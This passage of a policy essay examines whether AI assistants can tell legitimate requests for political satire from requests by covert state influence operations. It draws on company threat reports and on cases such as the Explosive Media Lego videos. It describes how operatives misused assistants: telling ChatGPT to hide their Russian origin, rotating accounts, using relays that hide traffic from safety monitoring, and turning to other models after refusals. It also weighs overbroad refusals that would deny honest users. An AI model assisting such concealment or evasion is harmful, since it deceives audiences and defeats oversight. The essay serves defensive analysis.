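# Political Satire, State Propaganda and AI Assistants: Handling Requests When Intent Cannot Be Seen

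## The problem: one request, two kinds of sender

Political satire criticises people or institutions through ridicule, exaggeration or irony that the author expects the audience to recognise. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude write it on request, and some also draw it. Governments and their contractors have used the same assistants in campaigns that hide who is speaking, and those campaigns produce satire too. An assistant usually cannot tell whether a request for satire comes from such a campaign, but it and the company behind it must still decide whether to help.

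Suppose three people ask an AI assistant, in the same words, to draw a cartoon of the US president sinking in a sea of his own tariffs. An American student wants it for a college newspaper. A Chinese dissident living abroad wants it for a pseudonymous newsletter that mocks both Washington and Beijing. A contractor for a Chinese government agency wants it for an X account that supposedly belongs to a worried father in Ohio.

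The right drawing is the same in all three cases. Anything that makes the cartoon funnier or clearer for the student also does so for the contractor. The contractor's use is wrong because the father in Ohio does not exist, but the request does not mention him.

The subject of a request is not a warning sign either. The Week's *5 political cartoons about the trade war with Canada* (2026) includes a David Horsey drawing of Donald Trump outside a castle flying the Canadian flag. Trump is firing a cannon labelled "tariffs" straight up, and the ball is about to land on his head. *Tariff turmoil*, a weekly roundup from Daryl Cagle's cartoon syndicate, reports that nearly all the syndicate's most-reprinted cartoons that week were about tariffs. A filter that treated tariffs as a suspicious subject would have flagged most of those cartoons.

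The contractor has real counterparts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. A separate group, also probably in China, asked for cartoons attacking US tariffs.

### Google's finding on satire

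In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, part of a series on how hackers and propagandists use AI, reported that actors from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing "political satire and propaganda" to advance specific ideas, both online and on physical media such as printed posters. Propaganda here means communication that advances the aims of a state or cause, whether it is true or false, open or hidden.

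Google had seen people in these campaigns ask Gemini for articles, other material and help with code, but it had not found the generated content in public circulation. It also reported that none of the attempts had given a campaign a breakthrough capability. It saw people using Gemini for ordinary productivity tasks such as research, drafting and adapting text for a local audience, but found no evidence of successful automation.

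The finding is thin, just one sentence with no example or count. It appears under a heading about the use of Gemini but does not say that Gemini made the satire. It is also hard to reconcile posters and posts that evidently exist with generated content that Google had not found anywhere. Google's analysts may have seen the requests in Gemini and the posters somewhere else, or they may have inferred the posters from what people typed. Google Threat Intelligence Group repeated the finding and both qualifications in the May 2026 edition of the tracker, adding that these actors seemed to be getting better at building tools for their own workflows and were using more AI-generated narration. So there is decent evidence that state campaigns want satire, but much less about how much of it they get from an assistant.

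Google responded in February by disabling the accounts and other assets involved. It also used what it had learned to strengthen the model and its classifiers (programs that screen for misuse), so that Gemini would refuse to help with "this type of misuse" in future.

The second measure is awkward because teaching a model to refuse a type of request affects everyone who makes that request, while disabling an account affects only its holder. This may not matter much when few people have honest reasons to make the request. But many people want political satire for honest reasons, and if "this type" includes it, Gemini would refuse the student and the dissident along with the contractor. Google did not say what the model had learned to refuse. It may have been something narrower, such as requests for comments in the voices of invented Americans, which would be much easier to defend.

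Elsewhere in the same document, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the same difficulty with computer code. Malware called HONESTCUE sends Gemini a fixed request for code and then runs whatever comes back. Google's analysts wrote that the request was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to look malicious to anyone who saw it without the surrounding malware. The cartoon request is likewise not malicious in itself and is unlikely to look malicious out of context.

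### Influence operations and how investigators describe them

Investigators would call the contractor's project a covert influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or why. An operative is a person who produces material for such an operation.

The companies define the term slightly differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) makes concealment essential, defining these operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a wider definition, which covers efforts to manipulate public discourse with intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically" while concealing their origin, sponsorship or coordination. Under that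 wording, a campaign could count even if its sponsor were openly known.

The same satire can be open or covert propaganda, depending on whether its source is disclosed. On 3 April 2025 the Chinese state network CGTN published an AI-generated music video in which, as Time reported, a female-sounding voice sang over images of Trump that his tariffs had "killed our cheap Chinese cars". The video was both satire and propaganda, and CGTN released it under its own name. If the contractor posted the same video unchanged through the father in Ohio, it would become material for a covert influence operation.

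Social media companies address this problem by looking at how accounts behave. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as several accounts or pages working together while deceiving others about who runs them and what they are doing. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's parent company, Meta, reserves the term for particularly sophisticated deception, in which false identities are central and the people running the network use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. When those people are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference. Meta says it applies these rules "agnostic of content or ideology".

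A wider scheme comes from Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separated three things that people tended to run together when they talked about disinformation:

- **Actors** are the people behind a campaign, who take part knowingly and hide their identity and intent.
- **Behaviour** is the set of techniques that let a few people look like many, such as automated accounts and paid engagement.
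- **Content** is what the campaign publishes.

François observed that public debate in the United States had focused on actors, the technology industry on behaviour, and governments on content. She thought governments focused on content because any user can look at a post and form an opinion of it, while tracing it to an actor or spotting a pattern across hundreds of accounts takes data that few outsiders have. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed adding distribution to these three.

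One of François's cases shows why platforms like to act on behaviour. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. The material included doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, meant to raise doubts about their health. It can be hard to settle whether such a picture is a smear or a crude joke, but Facebook did not have to, because its stated ground for the removal was that the people involved had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. An assistant that receives a single request for a picture can see the content but not any coordination or fake accounts behind it.

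### Who can see what

The assistant can see the conversation, any files the user uploads, and any instructions or stored memory the company supplies. Sometimes that is enough to suggest who is asking. The operators of the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that the writers were Russian. But the contractor can be more careful, and a bare request for a cartoon contains no such clue. Asking what the cartoon is for would not help much, since the contractor can lie. In the cyber part of its February tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group printed a prompt in which APT31, a hacking group based in China, began by claiming to be a security researcher.

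The company can look across many of an account's conversations and see how the user connects. In the June 2026 cases, OpenAI could see that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer access from China. The users also had ChatGPT polish their work reports. One report described how to build accounts with believable daily lives and keep Facebook from noticing that they were connected. Another user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site with comments. Such evidence supports account-level enforcement, meaning a warning or ban based on an account's activity over time.

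But one weakness of the account view is that it can make the dissident look more like the contractor than like the student. Both dissident and contractor may write in Chinese, use a VPN and hide behind a false name. The dissident has good reason to hide, because the same operatives asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. Telling dissident and contractor apart takes something like the work reports. François made a related point about social media, where anonymity and pseudonyms protect vulnerable people and banning either would do little to stop a well-funded state.

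Operatives can also spread their activity across many accounts so that little of it appears in any one. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bengali. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May edition described relay tools that pool many accounts behind one connection, which could hide individual traffic patterns from a company's safety monitoring.

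Once the cartoon leaves the assistant, the company can't see how it is used. According to Anthropic, an AI company may see an operation while operatives are still building it, which a social network usually cannot, but it can no longer see the operation once it goes live. It then depends on public reporting, other companies and open-source research. Outsiders sometimes supply the first lead as well. Anthropic began reviewing a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner.

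Social networks can see which accounts post and whether those accounts act together. Some signs of coordination are visible to any patient reader. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and one sign of coordination was that the sites had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. But Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned the content. Similarly, in OpenAI's August case, a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the campaign's supposed research institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operatives in Russia.

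Finding out who pays is often a job for governments, which have intelligence services and legal powers that companies lack. Governments can be slow, while an assistant has to answer the cartoon request in seconds. François describes a hoax from September 2014, in which a set of Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident in Louisiana that had never happened. Officials soon worked out that the story was false, but the large platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in Saint Petersburg, had run the accounts.

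### The argument for refusing

The case for having an assistant refuse such requests rests on four premises.

1. Operatives ask assistants for satire.
2. The assistant or its company can pick out their requests.
3. The assistant's help adds real harm, beyond what the campaign would do without it.
4. Refusing costs other people less than it saves.

If all four hold, the assistant should refuse. The sections that follow test each of them.

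The premises depend on one another. Suppose operatives do ask for satire but nobody can pick out their requests. A company could then refuse them only by refusing everyone who asks for the same thing, and the argument would depend entirely on the claim that this does little harm. The amount of harm depends partly on the base rate, the share of all such requests that come from operatives. If one request in ten came from an operative, it might be debatable whether stopping that one justified refusing the other nine. If it were one in a million, the benefit of refusing each operative's request would have to be enormous. Each of the other requests refused would be a false positive, a legitimate request that the assistant treats as part of an operation.

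The claim about harm has to be about marginal uplift, which is what the help adds to what the contractor could have done anyway with a human cartoonist or a different model. Google's two qualifications are evidence against a large uplift. They do not show that it is zero, because a campaign can save money and time without gaining any new capability, and content that Google failed to find may still have circulated.

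A company could reject the argument without having to serve the contractor. If it can identify the contractor from the account, it can close the account and still let the assistant draw the cartoon for the student and the dissident.

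## Satire, propaganda and deception: where they overlap

The first premise of the case for refusing is that operatives ask assistants for satire. Governments can use satire too, since a video can be satire in form and propaganda in purpose. In 2026, The Globe and Mail called a set of Iranian animations "supremely unsubtle political satire" and described them as part of a propaganda campaign. One of the animations showed Benjamin Netanyahu leading Donald Trump on a leash like a dog.

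Governments used ridicule long before AI. According to 404 Media (2026), America's enemies in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam scattered pamphlets and cartoons on battlefields to demoralise US troops, but few of these reached the American public. Social media now lets such material reach the public easily. RTÉ's *How Iran turned Lego videos and social media memes into weapons* explains that mocking videos are appealing because they can make a leader look ridiculous without having to rebut what the leader says. People with little interest in politics share them because they are funny, whether or not the videos change their minds.

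### Three separate questions

Whether a piece of political content is satire, whether it serves a state, and whether it deceives anyone are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Satire can be harmful and state propaganda need not be deceptive, even though people who say "it's only satire" usually mean that it is harmless, and people who say "it's state propaganda" usually mean that it is deceptive.

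The phrase "serves a state" is vague because it can cover work the state did not commission. Mahdi Hemmat, a 37-year-old nurse in Milwaukee, makes AI-generated Lego-style videos that praise Iran and criticise the United States, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026), which summarised a New York Post story. His videos are useful to Tehran, but NEWSru.co.il mentions no order or payment from anyone there. He has about 180,000 followers, and his subjects have included the commentator Laura Loomer and Senator Lindsey Graham. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* attributed Lego-style videos about the same two people to Explosive Media, a group in Tehran. These may well be different videos, but a viewer could not tell from the style alone which came from Tehran and which from Milwaukee.

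The useful sense of "serves a state" is the narrower one, in which a state makes, commissions or pays for the work. The wider sense would cover anyone who happens to agree with a foreign government.

Deception about facts leads people to believe something untrue about the world, as when they take a fake quotation for a real one. Deception about the source leads them to believe something untrue about who is speaking, as when a foreign agency poses as a neighbour. A false picture deceives people about facts only if they believe it, and nobody who sees the cartoon of Trump firing a cannon at a Canadian castle thinks he really did.

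Either kind can occur without the other. Every factual claim in the contractor's tariff cartoon could be true, but its readers would still be wrong about the father in Ohio. *Video that supposedly shows 'No Kings' protest in the United Kingdom* (Briceño, 2025) examined an example of the opposite case, an AI-generated clip of a protest against Trump. People in England did join the protests that day, but the scene in the clip was not real, regardless of who posted it.

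An assistant can more easily notice deception about facts. If someone asks for a realistic recording of a senator saying something the senator never said, the assistant can see most of the problem in the request itself, which it could not do with the contractor's cartoon.

Real cases fill many of the combinations:

| Case | Satire? | Made for a state? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego-style videos by Drew Ponder, an American critic of Trump | Yes | No | No |
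| Chinese state television's "white eagle" animation | Yes | Yes | Not about the source |
| Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | Yes | Probably, at least in part | About some facts, and about the group's ties to the state |
| Voice of America's broadcasts in Farsi | No | Yes | Not about the source |
| AI-generated clip of a "No Kings" protest in Britain | No | No known state | About facts |
| The Louisiana chemical hoax of 2014 | No | Yes | About facts and the source |

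### Explosive Media

Explosive Media is the hardest of these to classify. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a report from the Canadian foreign ministry's unit for tracking foreign influence campaigns, traces the group's accounts on Telegram and Instagram to 25 June 2025. The early videos were a minute long, in Farsi, with human presenters, and they drew few views. On 7 March 2026, a week after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the group switched to English and to AI-generated videos with Lego-style figures. Russian and Iranian state media accounts promoted the first of these videos within 12 hours. The group then opened accounts on TikTok and several other services, and kept posting in Farsi on Telegram.

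RRM Canada estimates that "at least 83 million users globally viewed the videos" in March 2026. It thinks the true number is higher, "likely 200 million users", because platforms often removed the videos. But when it discusses where the audience came from, it attributes "only 4 million user views (4.38 percent) of its 83 million total views" to accounts with a Russian or Iranian IP location. It is therefore unclear whether the 83 million counts users or views, which differ because one person can watch several videos.

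RRM Canada concluded from the 4.38 percent that Russian and Iranian state media did little to keep the videos circulating after the initial push. An account's location doesn't always show who controls it, but the conclusion is plausible because many others shared the videos. GB News, a British channel, posted one on TikTok with the caption "Iran state TV releases Lego animated propaganda video". Explosive Media is not state television, but the caption made viewers unlikely to mistake the video for the work of an ordinary American.

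The evidence of a state link is decent but indirect. RRM Canada writes in its summary that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but it assesses only that the group is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, the Supreme Leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. It reasons that a presenter in more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos strongly resembles a man whom Instagram listed as a collaborator on a Lego-style video of 17 March. Meta's guidelines require a collaborator to approve such a listing. That man had worked on Jalili's social media team during the 2024 presidential campaign, and Jalili's Telegram account later directed its followers to him at Explosive Media.

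The report dates that last message to June 2025, but an endnote in the PDF edition, Global Affairs Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), cites a Telegram post from 15 January 2025, five months before the group opened its accounts according to the report's own timeline. The man is still connected to Jalili despite this discrepancy, but the connection shows only that someone from a politician's team helped with the videos, not that Jalili ordered or paid for them.

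Some of the better evidence comes from the group itself. In a BBC interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline, a representative who calls himself Mr Explosive first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted that the government was a "customer". In earlier messages, he had told the BBC that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. Al Jazeera's *Vengeance For All How Irans Lego Videos Won Narrative War Against Trump* reports that a spokesperson similarly conceded that state media outlets were among the customers, but said the group was independent.

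The group's internet access also suggests a link to the government. During the war, the authorities cut most Iranians off from the global internet. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), that anyone with enough bandwidth to make and upload such videos was "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime". Mr Explosive told the BBC that he used "journalist internet" granted by the government. This is evidence that the government permitted the group's work, which is weaker than evidence that it controlled the group.

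The group has given varying accounts of itself. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) describes a recent interview with China's CGTN in which Mr Explosive again said that the government did not run the group. He named music sales and licensing as sources of income and claimed that a member of the US military gave the group part of his monthly pay. Two days after CGTN promoted the interview, PressTV, Iran's state-run English-language channel, celebrated the group's international recognition in *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World’s 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026).

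A studio can have a government customer without taking orders on every video, so "independent" and "the government is a customer" are not strictly contradictory. But a viewer who hears only that the group is independent and needs cryptocurrency donations is missing an important fact. The group obscures who commissions and pays for its work, though this concealment is milder than the contractor's, because the videos are plainly pro-Iranian and the group doesn't pretend to be a worried father in Ohio.

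The videos also mislead about facts. One showed Iranian forces capturing an American airman whose jet they had shot down, although US officials said special forces had rescued him on 4 April. Others showed power stations and airports in the Gulf in ruins, when most had suffered only limited damage. Viewers can recognise the videos as satire and still believe the stories they tell. One American TikTok influencer, for example, told her viewers that the Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had revealed that the rescue was really a mission to take uranium.

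#### The removal from YouTube

A YouTube spokesman told AFP that the company had terminated the group's channel for violating its "spam, deceptive practices and scams policies", according to Arab News' *YouTube terminates pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). He said the suspension took place on 27 March but did not elaborate. The group gave a different reason, complaining that YouTube had taken the channel down "again" for "violent content", as quoted in Combs's *Iran-linked AI Lego video account removed by YouTube*. YouTube and the group may have been describing different removals.

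Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied on 13 April. The Express Tribune's *Iran criticises YouTube ban on LEGO-style war satire channel* (2026) quotes him calling the channel "independent" and saying it had grown organically. He said the removal was meant to suppress the truth about an illegal war and protect the US administration's account from competition.

Baghaei was responding to an accusation that YouTube had not made, at least to AFP. YouTube's stated reason concerned conduct, much as Facebook's did in the Philippines, but YouTube did not explain what the deception was. It could have been fake engagement, hidden sponsorship, false claims about the war or something else, and outsiders cannot check the finding without knowing which. The lack of detail made it easier for Baghaei to present the removal as censorship of a point of view.

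#### The American version

An assistant would struggle to tell this work from Drew Ponder's. Ponder, a 40-year-old American, makes Lego-style videos mocking Trump and his cabinet, and told the Daily Beast that his politics were probably closest to those of Senator Bernie Sanders. He makes a video in an hour or two, using ChatGPT, Grok and the music generator Suno, and edits the clips himself. The Daily Beast's *How AI Satirist Turns MAGA Goons Into Lego Laughing Stocks* describes one in which a giant chicken spills tacos around a Lego Trump, a play on TACO, "Trump always chickens out". Explosive Media has used the same joke, including in a video that ends with Trump tearfully eating a taco. A request for song lyrics about a Lego Trump and a taco could come from either Ponder or Explosive Media.

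### Satire that a government signs

Unlike the satire in Ponder's case, Chinese state television's satire comes from a state, but it does not rely on deception. In the spring of 2026, China Central Television (CCTV) released a five-minute AI-generated animation in the style of a martial arts film. The Star's *China’s state media turns to social media and AI* (2026) describes a white eagle in royal dress who laughs wickedly before his army attacks a group of Persian cats. The cats lose their leader, vow to fight on and close a vital trade route. DW adds that the eagle makes everyone pay for "black iron essence" with "white eagle gold tickets", thinly disguised references to oil and dollars. China's official news agency, Xinhua, has made similar clips, including one in which a bald eagle in military uniform sings about taking whatever he wants, a reference to Trump's threats over Greenland.

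The whole animation is satire and serves a state, but CCTV posted it itself, as Chen reported in *White eagles and Persian cats*. People may object to the allegory, which *CCTV Makes an Anti-War AI Animation* (China-US Focus, 2026) interprets as a story about American overreach with China kept discreetly in the background. But selective storytelling is normal in satire, and neither the eagle nor the cats could deceive anyone about the facts of the war.

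Even so, a source that is open at first can become unclear when others repost the work. The animation reached English speakers after an X user added subtitles and reposted it, and that copy drew more than a million views in a few days. Whether those viewers knew that CCTV had made it depended on what the user told them. The Star also describes a "matrix" of accounts that promotes China's messages abroad, run by diplomats, state media, influencers and bots. If those bots pose as ordinary people, they hide where the messages come from.

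The United States government has made comparable material. On 18 October 2025, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests, Trump posted an apparently AI-generated video on his own platform, Truth Social. It showed him in a crown, dumping brown sludge on protesters from a jet marked "KING TRUMP", according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025). When the musician Kenny Loggins objected to its use of his song "Danger Zone", the White House replied with another line associated with the film *Top Gun*, according to Fortune's *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025).

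Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended the video, saying "He is using satire to make a point" (Salon, 2025). Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, responded with an AI-generated video of faeces landing on Johnson's head. The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson’s head* reports that he called that satire too. Both men were right about the form, because both videos use ridicule that the audience can recognise and appeared under the names of the politicians who posted them. People who find a president's contempt for protesters alarming are objecting to the message rather than the form.

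A video that Trump had posted the month before is less clear-cut. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rep. Madeleine Dean confronts House Speaker Mike Johnson about Trump sombrero post* (2025) describes it as a deepfake in which the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wore a sombrero and his Senate counterpart, Chuck Schumer, made fabricated comments. Trump posted it openly and the sombrero suggested a joke, but some viewers could still have thought Schumer said the invented words. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reports that Republicans described such videos as parody, while critics called them misinformation. Satire can mislead about facts, so under either label the video was misleading if viewers could not tell that the words were invented.

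#### Does "foreign" or "state" still matter?

The best reason to treat open and covert propaganda differently is that viewers can discount an animation they know CCTV made, but not one presented as the work of a father in Ohio. Another reason is consistency. Voice of America, which the US government runs, has broadcast to other countries for decades and, as Euronews (2026) noted, still does so in Farsi with a skeleton staff. A rule against helping any government speak openly to foreigners would be hard to defend if it applied to CCTV but not to Voice of America.

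The US State Department seems to disagree, at least about its rivals. The Star quotes recent cables that call foreign messaging campaigns by state-controlled media "a direct threat to US national security". Arguably, governments that censor at home also should not get help speaking freely abroad. China tightly controls its internet, and Iran let selected users post to the world while most of the population was offline. That objection is serious, but it concerns how those governments treat their own citizens and would apply equally to a press release, so it gives an assistant no reason to single out satire.

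Whether the source is a state matters more, in one respect, than whether it is foreign. A government has more money than Ponder and may be able to spread a video through accounts that look unconnected. It can also threaten the people it mocks. A domestic government may be the greater threat to them, because the protesters under Trump's jet live under his administration and CCTV has no power over them. But if an openly identified government asks for a cartoon, refusing needs a reason other than deception about the source.

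### Where creators draw the line

For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues conducted 55 interviews with 72 people, roughly half in Taiwan and half in India, around the two countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they interviewed only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers, so the findings about what creators think come from India alone.

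Their subject was AI-generated content meant to shape how people see others and events, which is broad enough to include most political cartoons. They sorted depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and by whether the portrayal flattered or attacked its subject:

- **Soft fakes** are flattering and obvious, such as a prime minister's face on a dancing rapper.
- **Auth fakes** are flattering and hidden, such as a speech that a candidate has authorised someone to dub into another language.
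- **Deep roasts** are derogatory and obvious. One put two Indian opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure.
- **Deep fakes** are derogatory and hidden, such as a speech altered to include something the candidate never said.

The scheme classes both Ponder's satire and Explosive Media's as deep roasts, because "hidden" refers to the use of AI, not to who is behind the content. It distinguishes an obvious caricature from a realistic fabrication, but not an American satirist from a foreign government posing as one.

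The Indian creators made much the same distinction, as they mostly wanted to persuade people and saw little need to fool them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said that his team had made an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was not real. He thought the message got through anyway. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began putting visible watermarks on his work after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal.

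This was partly self-protection, since deceptive depictions could bring defamation charges, and people whose livelihoods depended on their public reputations did not want clients to catch them cheating. Daepp and colleagues point out that these pressures do little to restrain people who are anonymous or work from another country. The contractor is anonymous and works abroad, so he has no public reputation to lose and does not answer to American courts.

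Some creators were also much less open about coordination than about cartoons. One influencer said it helped to have ChatGPT write many different captions for a campaign to get a hashtag trending, because people would otherwise notice the repetition and realise that "this is a sponsored thing". Daepp and colleagues call this technique AIPasta, an update of the practice of copying and pasting the same message across many accounts. It deceives readers about how many people are speaking and who is paying them, even if none of the captions contains a false statement or a realistic fake.

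## Documented campaigns that used assistants for cartoons and commentary

The best evidence that operatives ask assistants for satire comes from a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who asked for cartoons of Donald Trump. OpenAI banned their accounts and described the campaign, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", in its June 2026 report. The same report covered a separate group, "Data Center Bandwagon", whose members asked for comic strips about American electricity prices.

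### Tech and Tariffs

These users mostly wanted cartoons and short English comments about the technological rivalry between the United States and China. They wrote about tariffs, rare earths, AI and 5G, and repeatedly claimed that Washington wanted to dominate technology and make the rules. They told ChatGPT that the cartoons should show only Trump and leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. X accounts that OpenAI judged likely to be fake then posted the results.

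OpenAI does not mention any cartoon request being refused, and the requests do not seem to have given grounds for refusal. Leaving Xi out is a little odd for a cartoon about a rivalry between two countries, but many American cartoons about tariffs also show only Trump.

OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. Its main clue was the wording of their requests for "public opinion risk assessments" concerning protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai and people petitioning the authorities. OpenAI associated this wording with China's public security system, which includes the police, but a private contractor who wrote reports for the police would probably pick up the same language.

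The users also asked for large batches of comments in Chinese, often specifying the number, a short character limit and a colloquial tone. Some comments attacked the United States and Israel, others harassed Chinese dissidents, and others repeated antisemitic claims such as "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". OpenAI does not mention a refusal here either, although an assistant could recognise the antisemitism without knowing anything about the sender.

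The users asked ChatGPT for a concept for a surveillance system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but held back any ideas for collecting it.

### Data Center Bandwagon

The users in this group, who probably worked for the private technology firm with provincial government clients, had two audiences. For Americans, they requested comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. They based the strips on reporting in a real regional newspaper and asked ChatGPT to present data centres and AI as the source of the new demand, and ordinary households as the ones paying for it.

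Accounts that were probably fake posted this material on X next to links to real news stories about the auctions. The comic strips may therefore have contained no false statements. OpenAI called the subject a "legitimate debate" and wrote that the campaign had exploited existing public concerns. A comic strip about electricity prices isn't necessarily satire, so this case supports the first premise less directly than the Trump cartoons do.

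The other audience was Chinese people living abroad. The users asked for public information about Li Ying, then for insults to aim at his team's X account. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The refusal did not depend on who was asking, because the request was for abuse of a named person. The same rule would presumably have applied to an ordinary user with a grudge against Li.

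The users also posed as Chinese immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States. They had ChatGPT write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now in America, to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought the tactic was new because the invented people were meant to influence what a real person said.

### How far the campaigns spread

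OpenAI grades campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined the company, published through Brookings in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any of them.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
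4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far material travels. It does not measure whether anyone changed their mind, which is much harder to find out.

OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One, the lowest, because it had found the activity on only one platform and most posts drew little or no engagement. It gave Data Center Bandwagon no category but wrote that neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* said in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing".

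### Campaigns that asked for other things

The people behind most of the other campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 asked ChatGPT for something other than satire. Those behind one campaign wanted satire but apparently got it elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi in mid-October 2025, shortly before she became prime minister. The plan included negative comments, complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents, and an effort to stir up anger about American tariffs.

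ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found one of the hashtags listed in the report on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, next to memes mocking Takaichi. Four of the five cartoons from one Pixiv account were labelled as AI-generated, but they did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The most-viewed meme OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views.

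The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) is only half right. ChatGPT refused to help plan the Takaichi campaign, but it did edit the user's status reports on this sort of work. One report claimed that the user's province had 300 people running influence operations. Another claimed that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI could not confirm the second claim, but if it is true, these teams had an alternative whenever ChatGPT refused.

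The February report also covered accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user ordered batches of English comments. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. None of the X and Telegram accounts that posted the user's comments disclosed a link to Rybar. The user also had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running accounts on X and Telegram, and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. OpenAI placed the campaign at the top of Category Three.

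In August, OpenAI described the Russian campaign built around the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operatives used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website, much of which they had apparently copied from elsewhere. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copies, and the site named an Australian professor of food science as the author of one about migration. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

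The two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, also relied on respectable fronts. One was a Russian operation behind the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did much of the center's research, apparently in good faith and unaware that they worked for Russians. The operatives used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

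However, the operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have posed as a regional education office in Lima and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its first such rating for a campaign it had disrupted.

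The other October campaign came from Iran. Its operatives invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four but the campaign's social media comments only Category Two. The Decoder reported that no campaign in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, was rated above Category Two.

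So the first premise is true, but satire is a small part of what operatives ask for. OpenAI described seven covert influence operations in its February, June and August reports, and cartoons or comic strips from ChatGPT appeared only in the two June cases. Short comments were much more common. OpenAI gave the campaign with the clearest orders for satire the lowest rating of any it graded in 2026. The highest-rated campaign used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork.

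### Where the telling evidence lay

#### In a single request

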